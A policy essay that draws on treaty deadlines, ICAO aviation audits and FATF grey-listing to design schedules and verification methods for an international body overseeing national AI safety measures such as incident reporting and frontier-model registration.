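The least developed countries have never had to apply most of the agreement. In 2005 WTO members extended the deadline to July 2013. They later extended it to July 2021 and then to July 2034, more than 28 years after the original date. The last extension, of 13 years, was the longest. Members have little basis for refusing, because under the agreement they "shall" grant an extension when a least developed country makes a properly reasoned request.

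Such a long delay can be reasonable when the duty mainly benefits other countries. Most of the patents that a very poor country would enforce belong to foreign companies, and enforcing them can make medicines more expensive. Bangladesh built a large generic drug industry partly because it did not have to grant patents on medicines. The delay also did little harm to richer countries, because their companies lost few sales in such small markets.

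The same could happen to an AI objective if poor countries saw it mainly as a service to American and Chinese developers. An incident office should be less prone to this, because it would also warn the country about attacks on its own banks and hospitals. Registering frontier models does much less for a country with no frontier developer, which is another reason to start that duty only when one appears.

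One useful provision of the 2005 extension barred least developed countries that already had stronger patent laws from weakening them during the extra time. A similar clause for AI would stop countries from using a grace period to repeal existing safeguards.

### The EU AI Act's dates for governments

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for governments as well as companies. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and until 2 August 2026 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, where a company can try out a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

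Most member states missed the first date, although they are rich by world standards and mainly had to choose an office and give it legal powers. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do this in February 2026, six months late, and parliament still had to pass it. A dispute between data protection and telecoms regulators, or an election, may delay a government's decision. Spain was quicker with its sandbox and had selected the first participants by the spring of 2025.

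Governments' delays also helped companies get more time. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, its reasons included delays in setting up national authorities and finishing technical standards. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). It also gave governments until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

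Postponing the rules for companies makes some sense if the authorities aren't ready to enforce them. But governments also learn from this that missing one deadline can get the next one dropped, and companies that oppose regulation gain a reason to hope that their regulator will be slow.

### Why some dates held

Of these cases, only the Montreal Protocol set a demanding deadline that nearly every state met. It differs from the others in too many ways for a simple comparison, so comparisons within a single regime are more useful.

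Russia's delay suggests that funding affects whether countries meet their deadlines. Russia had the same 1996 deadline as other developed countries but stopped production only after donors paid to close its factories. The results for developing countries, which had the fund from the start, also suggest this. The trade agreement shows that a promise of help in a treaty is not enough, and that money for things like computer systems has to reach the country before the work begins.

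The requests for more time under the trade agreement also suggest that deadlines are harder to meet when several agencies have to cooperate. The same governments chose their own dates for each measure, but asked for far more extensions for the single window than for measures that one office can handle. The health regulations needed even more cooperation, between laboratories, hospitals, ports and animal health services. An AI objective will be easier to meet on time if one office can do most of the work.

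The EU states missed their deadline even though they had money and the task was easy, so a lack of means cannot fully explain the delay. Very little happened to them on 3 August 2025. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, countries outside the treaty lost access to supplies, and companies inside it knew their market would close on a set date, which gave them a reason to press their governments for clear rules in good time.

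Intermediate dates probably help too. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use 11 years before they had to end it, so the parties could see early which countries needed help. The health regulations had one main date, and about 150 states missed it.

Deadlines can also encourage superficial compliance. A minister facing a December deadline can open an office with no staff, or copy another country's law without the money to enforce it. The final deadline in a schedule should therefore be for passing a test, such as the incident drills, with earlier deadlines for adopting laws and opening offices.

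### Who should get more time

A grace period is safest when the risk is additive. Each ton of CFCs that rich countries stopped using helped the ozone layer, even while developing countries were still using them. With a weakest-link risk, a grace period for one state can cancel the efforts of the rest. In the weakest-link version of the ten-state example, the nine states with safeguards would be much better off paying the tenth state's full cost of 3 units than giving it extra years.

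Ten years is also too long for AI. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years and about 33,000 in ten. A country with no frontier developer at the start of a ten-year grace period could easily end it with companies that train models far more capable than today's best.

Dividing states by income would also cause a problem with China, which counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but has some of the world's leading AI developers. If China received extra time to register frontier models, the United States would have a good reason to refuse to join. American senators objected to the Kyoto Protocol partly because it gave China no target. Deadlines for objectives about frontier models should therefore depend on a state's role in frontier AI, and deadlines for objectives about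 readiness should depend on its resources.

Sorting countries into groups with different deadlines invites lobbying, since every government will look for a reason to belong to the slowest group. This is a reason to have few groups and to define them by criteria that outsiders can check, such as whether a company in the country has trained a model above the threshold. It is also an argument for a single deadline, but the health regulations set one for everyone, and 151 of 193 states did not meet it.

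### A schedule for incident reporting

The earlier example gave every state until the end of 2028 to be able to receive a report of a serious AI incident and pass it on within three days. The schedule below, an illustration that no body has proposed, keeps that date for the states where it matters most and gives others longer. It assumes that states adopt the objective in November 2027, when Guterres's year ends.

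| Step | States that host a frontier developer | Other states with a national cyber incident response team | States without such a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named official who can receive a warning at any hour | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| An office with a public reporting channel (level 1) | 31 March 2028 | 30 September 2028 | 30 June 2029 |
| A legal duty on companies to report within 72 hours (level 2) | 30 June 2028 | 30 June 2029 | 30 June 2030 |
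| Success in at least ten of twelve drills (level 3) | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |
| Longest possible extension of the last date | None | Six months | One year |

All states have the same deadline for naming an official, because this requires almost no resources and because a warning system is of little use to a country that has nobody to contact. Later deadlines differ between states, because a state without a cyber response team has to hire and train people first. Small states could share an office, as long as each had a law requiring its companies to report to that office.

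The first group has little time, but many of its members would start from existing rules. The United States could begin with New York's 72-hour limit, which takes effect in January 2027, and arrange for the federal government to pass the reports on. The body would run two drills a month in the second half of 2028. A state that failed narrowly would get a second try in early 2029, but the published record would show that it missed the deadline.

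A state would change groups if its circumstances changed. If a company in a third-group state trained a model above the threshold, that state's government would have six months to meet every step. Without this rule, a developer could gain time by moving to a country with a later deadline. The rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, which kept countries with heavy CFC use from claiming extra time.

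To get an extension, a government would have to publish a plan that named the missing step, the person responsible and a new date. It could extend each date only once, and the body would count a failure to report as a missed date. Under these rules, the 48 states that told WHO nothing in 2014 would have appeared on a public list, and the 81 that asked for a second extension would not have received one.

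Funding is the weakest part of the schedule. The dates for the third group are realistic only if funds arrive by about mid-2028, and the fund that Guterres proposed had no named donors in November 2026. The body could extend these states' deadlines by one month for each month the money is late, so that poor countries are not blamed when rich ones pay late. But then donors could postpone the objective indefinitely by not paying. To limit the damage, the body could set a final date, such as the end of 2032, after which it would run a regional office for any state that still had none.

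## How an outside body checks what a state has done

Deadlines like these are of little use unless the body can find out which states have met them. It can ask each government (a self-report), ask experts from other countries to assess it (a peer review), or send its own inspectors with a fixed list of questions (an audit).

### From questionnaire to inspection

Take the office that has to receive reports of AI incidents and pass them on within three days.

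For a self-report, the body sends the government a questionnaire. An official fills it in, a minister approves the answers, and the body publishes them. This takes the government a few days and the body almost no work, so the body can cover 193 states every year, and no outsider has to enter the country. But the official often works for the office being assessed and will seldom want to report that it doesn't work. Other officials give wrong answers in good faith because nobody has ever tested the office.

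A peer review usually starts with the same self-assessment. Specialists from several other countries read it, visit for about a week, interview the staff and write a report, which the government can normally comment on before publication. The staff get advice from people who run similar offices in their own countries. A review requires travel and the time of experts who are already scarce. When a review fails, it is usually because the reviewers were too polite, since a reviewer whose own country is next has a reason to be gentle. Two teams may also judge the same office differently.

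Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) suggest in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the UN's Universal Periodic Review could inspire the follow-up to its AI dialogue. Under the review, governments question each state about its human rights record every five years or so. Nearly every state takes part, but the state under review decides which recommendations to accept, and friendly governments often use their speaking time for praise.

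An audit requires a state to prove what it has done. Inspectors ask every state the same list of questions and want evidence for each answer, such as an office's log or a message it sent abroad outside working hours. This makes results easier to compare, but the body needs trained inspectors and a right of entry, and governments are reluctant to grant that right. Inspectors also tend to check only what is on the list, and a government that knows the list can prepare for it.

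### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has the most developed audit system of this kind. It sets minimum standards for matters such as pilots' licences, airports and accident investigation. A state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO.

States make that notification themselves, and this works only moderately well. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. About 80% have difficulty identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the official handbook for pilots flying in their airspace. Many regulators lack staff who understand the standards well enough to see where national rules differ from them.

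ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. A full audit has five steps:

1. ICAO chooses states according to risk, looking at earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems. It announces the next year's schedule in June.
2. The auditors work through a standard list of questions. The 2020 edition, which they used from 2022 to 2024, had 790.
3. They mark each answer satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. If they cannot get enough evidence, they mark it not satisfactory and issue a written finding.
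4. ICAO divides the number of satisfactory answers by the number of applicable questions. If 700 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 483, its score for "effective implementation" is 69%.
5. The state corrects the problems, and ICAO checks the evidence before it closes a finding. It can check a new law from its headquarters, but it sends a team to see whether inspections really happen.

A state could score 90% and still have one dangerous gap, because every question counts equally in the overall score. Auditors can therefore raise a significant safety concern, a warning that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic control properly. According to ICAO (2025), nine concerns remained unresolved at the end of 2024 in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Figures in AFCAC's *Abuja Safety Targets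 Gaps and Implementation Status* (2026) show that the number in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to one in 2021, then rose to three.

### What the scores show

The world average reached 69% in 2025, ICAO announced in July 2026. For the 159 states with data from the current form of the audit, the average rose by about six points between 2014 and 2024. ICAO also breaks the scores down into eight elements of oversight:

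| What the questions cover | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Organisation and functions of the authorities | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
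| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points in the top five rows, which cover what a regulator needs before it can work, and by 3.7 in the bottom three, which cover the work itself. In West and Central Africa, states averaged 83% for having an aviation law in 2024 but 36% for resolving safety problems. A body that counted only AI laws would miss this kind of gap. ICAO has recently trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that exist on paper from those that people use, according to ICAO's *Insight* (2026).

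Accident investigation has the lowest score of the audited subjects, at 56%. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and 38% have a process that ensures effective investigation of serious incidents, which include near-accidents. ICAO began auditing this subject six years later than some others, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a warning for AI incident reporting, because aviation regulators find a comparable task hard even after decades of practice.

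A state's score can also fall between audits. Among 89 repeat audits over ten years, 50 produced a higher score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 produced a lower one, by an average of 15. ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit, but in its figures for 2022 to 2024 alone the average change was slightly below zero, with 25 rises averaging 11 points and 17 falls averaging 17. ICAO tends to pick states with known problems for audit, so the states it does not pick may be doing better.

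Old scores are a weakness of the system. ICAO completed 36 full audits in those three years, and at that pace, visiting every member would take 16 years. It relies heavily on auditors lent by governments. In 2025 it carried out 20 activities of all kinds, and states postponed seven. Auditors identified 2,862 problems that year and closed 985, according to ICAO. The programme's new head sees a need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has made no decision. ICAO has already adopted a procedure for states that keep postponing their audits, which allows it to demand information from them and, if necessary, raise a significant safety concern.

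### Help for states that score badly

In 45% of states, aviation authorities cannot reliably recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. AI regulators would find this even harder because AI companies pay so much.

In aviation, states that are short of staff mainly deal with the problem by sharing them. A single Eastern Caribbean authority oversees aviation for several small island states, and East Africa and the Pacific have similar regional offices. ICAO has begun to assess these offices too, so that governments know how far they can rely on them. Each state remains legally responsible and needs some staff of its own who can understand what the regional office tells them.

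Large improvements are possible. Nigeria's score rose from 70% to a preliminary 91% in its latest assessment, according to the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC). ICAO's *Towards the 2026-2028 Edition of the Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2024) proposes that every region identify by 2026 which states need assistance, and arrange it by 2028.

### Targets that most states could not reach

ICAO's safety plan for 2023 to 2025 called for every state to reach a score of 75% by 2024, 85% by 2026 and 95% by 2030. ICAO's *Status of GASP Targets for the 2023-2025 Edition* (2024) reports that at the end of September 2023, about 49% of states were above 75%, 30% were above 85% and 5% were above 95%. If the base is the 187 audited states, that means 92, 57 and 9 states. The world average was 69% then and has barely changed since, so about half of the states probably missed the 2024 target.

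Results on other dated targets were worse. All states were due to have the foundation of a national safety programme by 2023, but only three had it fully in place. ICAO listed three further targets as "not measured", including one for states to seek help if they expected to fall short.

Some people in aviation had concluded that the high percentages were counterproductive. A state at 40% knew it could not reach 75% in time, so the target gave it little reason to start. ICAO therefore proposed a different kind of target for 2028. Every state would improve in a few weak areas, such as the number of qualified accident investigators, and none would score below the 2025 world average in those areas. The fixed 2025 baseline matters because states cannot all reach a current average unless they all score the same. ICAO's *The Global Strategy for the Continuous Improvement of Aviation Safety* (2025)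 confirms that the final plan replaced the general percentages with narrower targets.

The illustrative schedule for AI incident reporting avoids this mistake, because even a weak state can manage its first step of naming an official.

### When other countries do their own checks

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but individual countries can keep foreign airlines out, and several use ICAO's standards to decide when. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started assessing foreign regulators against those standards in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. It does not rate each airline. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

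The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines, which sometimes includes every airline that a particular country has certified. Trager and colleagues note that China accepts foreign crew licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Thailand shows how the checks interact. ICAO audited it in January 2015 and raised a significant safety concern about how it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's full rating until April 2025.

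The seven-year gap arose partly because ICAO had to decide whether Thailand had resolved one specific concern, whereas the FAA assessed the regulator more broadly. A second inspector can catch what the first one missed, but a country that fails may suspect the inspecting country of a commercial motive. While Mexico had the lower rating from 2021 to 2023, American airlines could add flights between the two countries and Mexican airlines could not.

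### Whether better scores mean fewer accidents

ICAO makes the case for its programme with a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the actual number, which fell. The other shows how many there would have been as traffic grew if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975 to 1999. The gap between the lines is large, but aircraft and training also improved after 1999, and ICAO gives technology part of the credit. The chart does not compare states with high and low scores, so it cannot show whether a better score makes a state safer.

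Such a comparison would be difficult because fatal accidents are rare. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025. At those rates the average state has one every 20 to 50 years. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 even though fatal accidents fell, because a single crash killed 260 people. Rich states also tend to have both newer aircraft and better regulators, so a simple correlation would prove little. The scores are evidence of competent oversight rather than of safety, though competent oversight probably prevents crashes.

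### Health officials and their visitors

In public health, many countries have both reported on themselves and been assessed by outsiders. Each government fills in an annual questionnaire about its ability to detect and stop outbreaks. Since 2016, governments have also been able to volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, which WHO introduced after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The government first scores itself from 1 to 5 on about 50 indicators. Foreign and international experts then spend about a week in the country, where they question officials, visit some facilities and agree on final scores with the government. More than 100 countries have taken part.

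Governments generally rate themselves somewhat higher in the questionnaire than the visitors do. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, for several reasons:

- The questionnaire and the evaluation ask different questions, sometimes in different years.
- Governments that volunteer for a visit may be more candid than those that do not.
- The visitors see the government's own scores first and need its agreement to the final ones, which probably pulls the two sets of scores together.

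An AI body could measure how much governments' self-reports differ from visitors' findings in a sample of states. The government and the visitors would answer the same questions in the same month without seeing each other's answers. If the answers nearly always matched, the body could rely on self-reports elsewhere and save most of its money.

Outside assessment also has limits. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found no correlation between countries' evaluation scores and how fast they detected Covid-19 or how many people died of it early in the pandemic. Countries with high scores often had older populations and counted deaths more completely, which would hide some benefit of preparation. The evaluations also could not measure whether leaders would use the laboratories and plans they had. An audit of a government's emergency powers over AI would have the same problem, since a minister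 who performs well in a rehearsal may still hesitate to shut down a popular model.

### How each AI objective could be checked

Ho and colleagues point out that monitoring can vary greatly in how intrusive and how effective it is. For the seven objectives, the body could work inwards from documents to companies:

| Objective | From public documents | By questioning or testing the regulator | With access to companies or data centres |
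|---|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | Its law, budget and published decisions | Staff skills and a sample of case files | Hardly needed |
| Registration of frontier models | The legal duty and a list of released models | The date on which it learned of each model | A search for models that nobody registered |
| Testing before release | The legal duty and published results | Records of who tested what, and when | A repeat of the test on an unreleased model |
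| Incident reporting | The legal duty and contact details | Unannounced drills and the office's log | A search for incidents that a company hid |
| Security of model weights | Companies' descriptions of their defences | Reports of the regulator's own inspections | An attempted break-in |
| Oversight of large data centres | Building permits and satellite images | Its list of sites, owners and customers | A count of chips and a check of usage records |
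| Emergency powers | The law that grants them | A timed rehearsal with officials | A rehearsal in which a company cuts off a model |

The middle column is enough for most of the three readiness objectives (an authority, incident reporting and emergency powers). Documents show much less about the other four. For example, a law can require strong security for model weights, but reading it doesn't show whether a thief could steal them.

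A test of a regulator has to be hard enough that a weak regulator would fail it. Bąk and colleagues warn that some countries' regulators cannot evaluate a frontier model, and a questionnaire would probably not reveal this. Medical laboratories are tested on samples whose contents only the test organiser knows. An AI body could similarly train a dangerous behaviour into an old open-weight model, give copies to national testers and see which of them found the behaviour within two weeks. Because the model's weights are already public, no company would have to reveal anything.

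### The fear of inspectors as spies

Governments with leading AI companies worry that international inspectors would pass secrets to rivals. Trager and colleagues take this seriously, and note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to learn about nuclear technology. An inspector in an AI company could do harm without stealing a model's weights, for example by memorizing a new training method that might fit on one page.

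Trager and colleagues propose that the national regulator inspect companies and the international body audit the regulator. In the United States, for example, an American official would see a company's training plans, and a foreign auditor would check whether the official had done the job properly. The auditor might choose three models at random from the register and ask for their files. Each file would show when the company notified the regulator, who tested the model, what the regulator decided and whether anyone followed up, even with the technical pages covered.

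This exposes much less than an inspection of the developer, but a regulator's files may still describe weaknesses in a company's defences or explain how a model could help someone make a weapon. In aviation, ICAO runs a separate set of audits on protection against attacks and keeps the details on a secure website. ICAO reported 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 states at the end of 2024, but did not name the states. An AI body could likewise keep its reasons confidential when it publishes that a state has failed the objective on model weights. States could also be allowed to refuse individual inspectors, as they can with nuclear inspectors, provided that they could not refuse all of them.

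The bigger problem with auditing only regulators is that the auditor depends on their honesty and skill. The United States had a high aviation score when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. An auditor with a list of questions about procedures could easily have missed both problems. AI regulators are at least as likely to depend on the companies they oversee, because few people outside those companies understand the newest models.

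Governments may also have a reason to protect a national champion. If a regulator knows that a company broke the rules and says nothing, its file on the company will still look complete. The body could reduce this risk by taking tips from whistleblowers and comparing the regulator's records with chip sales or incidents abroad. For the few companies at the frontier, it might eventually need direct access under strict conditions, for example with inspectors who work only on the company's premises and take away only a yes-or-no answer. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they add that major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

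### What a body could check now

A body with a small staff could start in 2027 without entering a single company:

1. It could read the relevant laws, budgets and published decisions of all 193 UN members, and let each government correct mistakes.
2. It could send a test message to every public channel for AI incidents and record how long the reply takes. Where a government agreed, it could follow the message through to other countries.
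3. It could list the frontier models that companies released in the past year and ask each home regulator when it first learned of them. A regulator that learned of a model from the news does not have a working register, whatever its law says.
4. It could compare a government's list of large data centres with satellite images, building permits and power contracts.
5. It could offer national testers the model with the hidden dangerous behaviour.

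The first, third and fourth checks need little or no consent from the government. If it refuses to answer questions, the body would publish the fact that it refused. ICAO counts missing evidence as a failure. That rule would be harsh in the first year, when many governments will not yet have kept the right records, so the body could begin with a separate grade for "no evidence". This grade would also help governments that have good arrangements but publish little, a problem for the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries.

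The cost would be modest. If the desk work takes one person a week for each state, four full-time analysts could cover every state in a year. Two-week visits by six people to ten states a year would require about three more full-time staff. Even if the body needed twice as many staff as this rough estimate suggests, it would need about 14 people and a travel budget.

An outside body would learn most from these checks about released models and governments that cooperate, and almost nothing about models that companies have trained but use only internally. Those models appear on no public list, and a company's home regulator can report one only if the law requires the company to disclose it and the company complies.

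## What follows when a state falls short

Suppose two states fail the 2028 incident drills. One has an office with two employees, nobody on duty at night and an unreliable internet connection. The other has a well-paid team that received every test message on time but waited for a minister's approval before warning anyone abroad, because the minister did not want to embarrass a national AI company. Both states get the same grade, but money and training would help only the first, and a penalty makes sense only for the second.

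### Lack of means or lack of will

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about which of these states is more typical. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) thought it was the first. They argued that governments seldom put years of officials' time into negotiating rules they plan to break. States usually fall short for one of three other reasons: the wording is vague enough for honest disagreement; the government lacks money, skills or control over its own territory; or the change takes longer than the treaty allows. Penalties solve none of these problems. They also hurt the states that impose them, which is why states rarely do.

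On this view, the body should publish reliable information about what each state has done, settle disputes about the wording of the objectives, ask governments that fall short to explain why, and fund what those governments lack.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) agreed that states keep most of their treaties, but doubted that this was good news, because states may mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain from cheating, so it needs a larger penalty. High compliance without penalties may therefore mean only that the treaty is shallow.

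The WTO's customs agreement illustrates their point. Members have a high rate of compliance, but they chose most of the dates themselves.

Downs and his colleagues would have the body set the penalty before raising its demands, and make it large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. In the additive ten-state example, the penalty would have to be more than 2.2 units a year.

Each explanation fits some real cases. Russia's delay in ending CFC production suggests a lack of means, while EU governments' delay in naming their AI authorities does not. The body can test which explanation applies by offering to pay for the missing staff and equipment. If a government accepts and then passes the drills, it had lacked the means. If it refuses, or takes the money and still holds back warnings, the body has good evidence of another problem.

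### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions now take part, most of them through nine regional bodies. Its rules have no legal force, but governments quickly change their laws when it threatens to name them publicly for falling short.

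FATF has 40 recommendations about the laws, institutions and powers that a country should have. For example, banks should have to verify who their customers are. It also has 11 "immediate outcomes", which describe what an effective system achieves. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that evaluators grade a country separately on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and on each outcome, from high to low effectiveness. A country with excellent laws can therefore still get low grades for effectiveness.

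The evaluations are thorough peer reviews. For Canada's latest evaluation, specialists from six member countries and a regional body spent three weeks in the country in November 2025. They held more than 80 sessions with about 700 people and produced a 400-page report, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). Canada received grades of "substantial" on six outcomes and "moderate" on five, and it has three years to complete 12 priority actions.

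A country with much worse results goes through a longer procedure, most of which FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* sets out:

1. Poor grades trigger a review. Under the criteria in that document, 20 or more recommendations with serious shortcomings were enough, and so were low grades on six or more outcomes.
2. The country normally has a year to fix the problems before FATF names it in public.
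3. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with it, and senior politicians must commit to the reforms.
4. FATF publishes the country's name and what it still has to do. Experts meet its officials three times a year to discuss progress and give advice, as FIA (2025), Uganda's financial intelligence agency, describes.
5. Once the country has completed the plan, a team visits to confirm this, and FATF takes it off the list.

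FATF calls this list "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", but it is commonly known as the grey list. FATF asks banks to take its findings into account, but does not tell them to treat every customer from a listed country as suspicious. The black list carries harsher measures. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator, reports that FATF tells countries to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks and to close those banks' branches on their territory. FATF also calls for countermeasures against Iran and extra checks on business with Myanmar.

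FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The remaining 18 are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Vietnam's plan is overdue, and FATF will "consider next steps" if the country does not make tangible progress by February 2027.

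### What the lists do to laws and money

*"Black and grey" lists*, by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, reports that FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly named 112. About three quarters of those named (85) had made the necessary reforms and left the process. Trager and colleagues cite another FATF figure, that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither figure shows what countries would have done without the lists.

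Julia Morse (2019) came closer to answering that question. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing as FATF requires. Listed countries did so faster, and the effect of listing was stronger in those that depended more on international markets. From interviews, she concluded that banks do much of the enforcing because they treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business.

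Studies of the money itself disagree about the size of the effect:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), for the International Monetary Fund | 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000 to 2017 | Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) | Payment messages between banks | Listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent as many as before |
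| Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) | Bank flows for 126 countries, 1996 to 2014 | No general penalty for listed countries |

Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other features of each economy to control for. Their estimate is very large, and some of it may reflect the problems that led to the listing, since a government that cannot police its banks often has other problems. The payments study counted payments rather than measuring their value, so its result does not contradict theirs. It seems that listing often reduces the money coming into a country, but that nobody knows by how much.

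A state can pass better laws without changing behaviour. For a 2014 book, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. International rules require such firms to check a customer's identity, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof. Firms in rich countries such as the United States did worse than those in tax havens, many of which had faced years of pressure over their laws. This supports applying pressure, but it also shows that rich countries can write a rule and neglect it at home.

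Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. An AI body and its critics would have a similar problem.

### Poor countries and the grey list

A country with a $20 billion economy would receive about $1.5 billion less foreign capital a year if inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP. Poor countries are also the most likely to fail an evaluation. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed across the least developed countries as having low effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

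FATF warns banks not to cut off whole groups of customers and asks them to protect aid and the money that migrants send home. But a bank that earns little from a poor country may find it cheaper to leave than to check each customer, because it has to pay for any mistake and bears little of the harm to the families it stops serving.

Governments can also use the rules as a pretext. Daily FT's *UN warns Sri Lanka risks failing FATF test with blanket curbs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN's senior official in Sri Lanka warned the country against using its financial crime rules to justify blanket restrictions on civil society. A government could misuse an AI minimum in the same way by citing "emergency powers" to block a chatbot that criticises it.

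FATF changed its listing criteria in October 2024, for the round of evaluations now under way. FATF (2024) gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion, up from $5 billion. It will exempt the least developed countries unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk, and can give them two years to improve instead of one. FATF expects these changes to halve the number of listed countries with little capacity. In October 2026 it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

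Exempting the poorest countries is hard to reconcile with FATF's argument that global safeguards are only as strong as those of the weakest jurisdiction. But it is less dangerous than that argument implies, because criminals need banks that can move large sums without attracting attention, and a country with a tiny financial sector has few of those. An AI body could use the same reasoning to be lenient with a state that has neither AI developers nor large data centres.

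Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research group, wanted FATF to go further. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he called for higher standards for the financial centres that handle much of the world's illicit money.

FATF's evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, shows why. The country did well overall. It received high or substantial grades on nine of the 11 outcomes and met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. But American companies can still hide their owners, because the government exempted companies formed in the United States from a 2021 law on reporting owners. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents also still lack a comprehensive set of duties. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the country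 has three years to follow a plan for fixing the main problems, under closer follow-up than normal. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that FATF calls the gaps "longstanding".

The United States received good grades in other areas, so FATF did not necessarily treat it leniently. But an overall grade can hide a single gap, and a gap in a financial system that large may matter more than the failures of ten small states. FATF has listed some of its own members in recent years, including South Africa and Turkey. It has never listed the United States or China, and Russia is on neither list, although FATF suspended its membership in 2023.

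### Treaties and public ratings in other fields

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of whether treaties have their intended effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the design features they examined, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to improve those other treaties.

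Trager and colleagues cite this study in support of tying AI rules to trade, but it supports them only in part. The successful treaties were about trade and finance, where a government often gains directly from keeping the rules. Using trade to punish a state for poor AI safety is different. Enforcement mechanisms are also rare in other fields, so there is little evidence for them. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a treaty that only states good intentions would change what states do.

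Ratings can work without a treaty. Since 2001 the United States has published a yearly report that grades other countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also more likely if it put them on a "watch list". Countries in the lowest tier can lose American aid, but those on the watch list had not yet lost anything.

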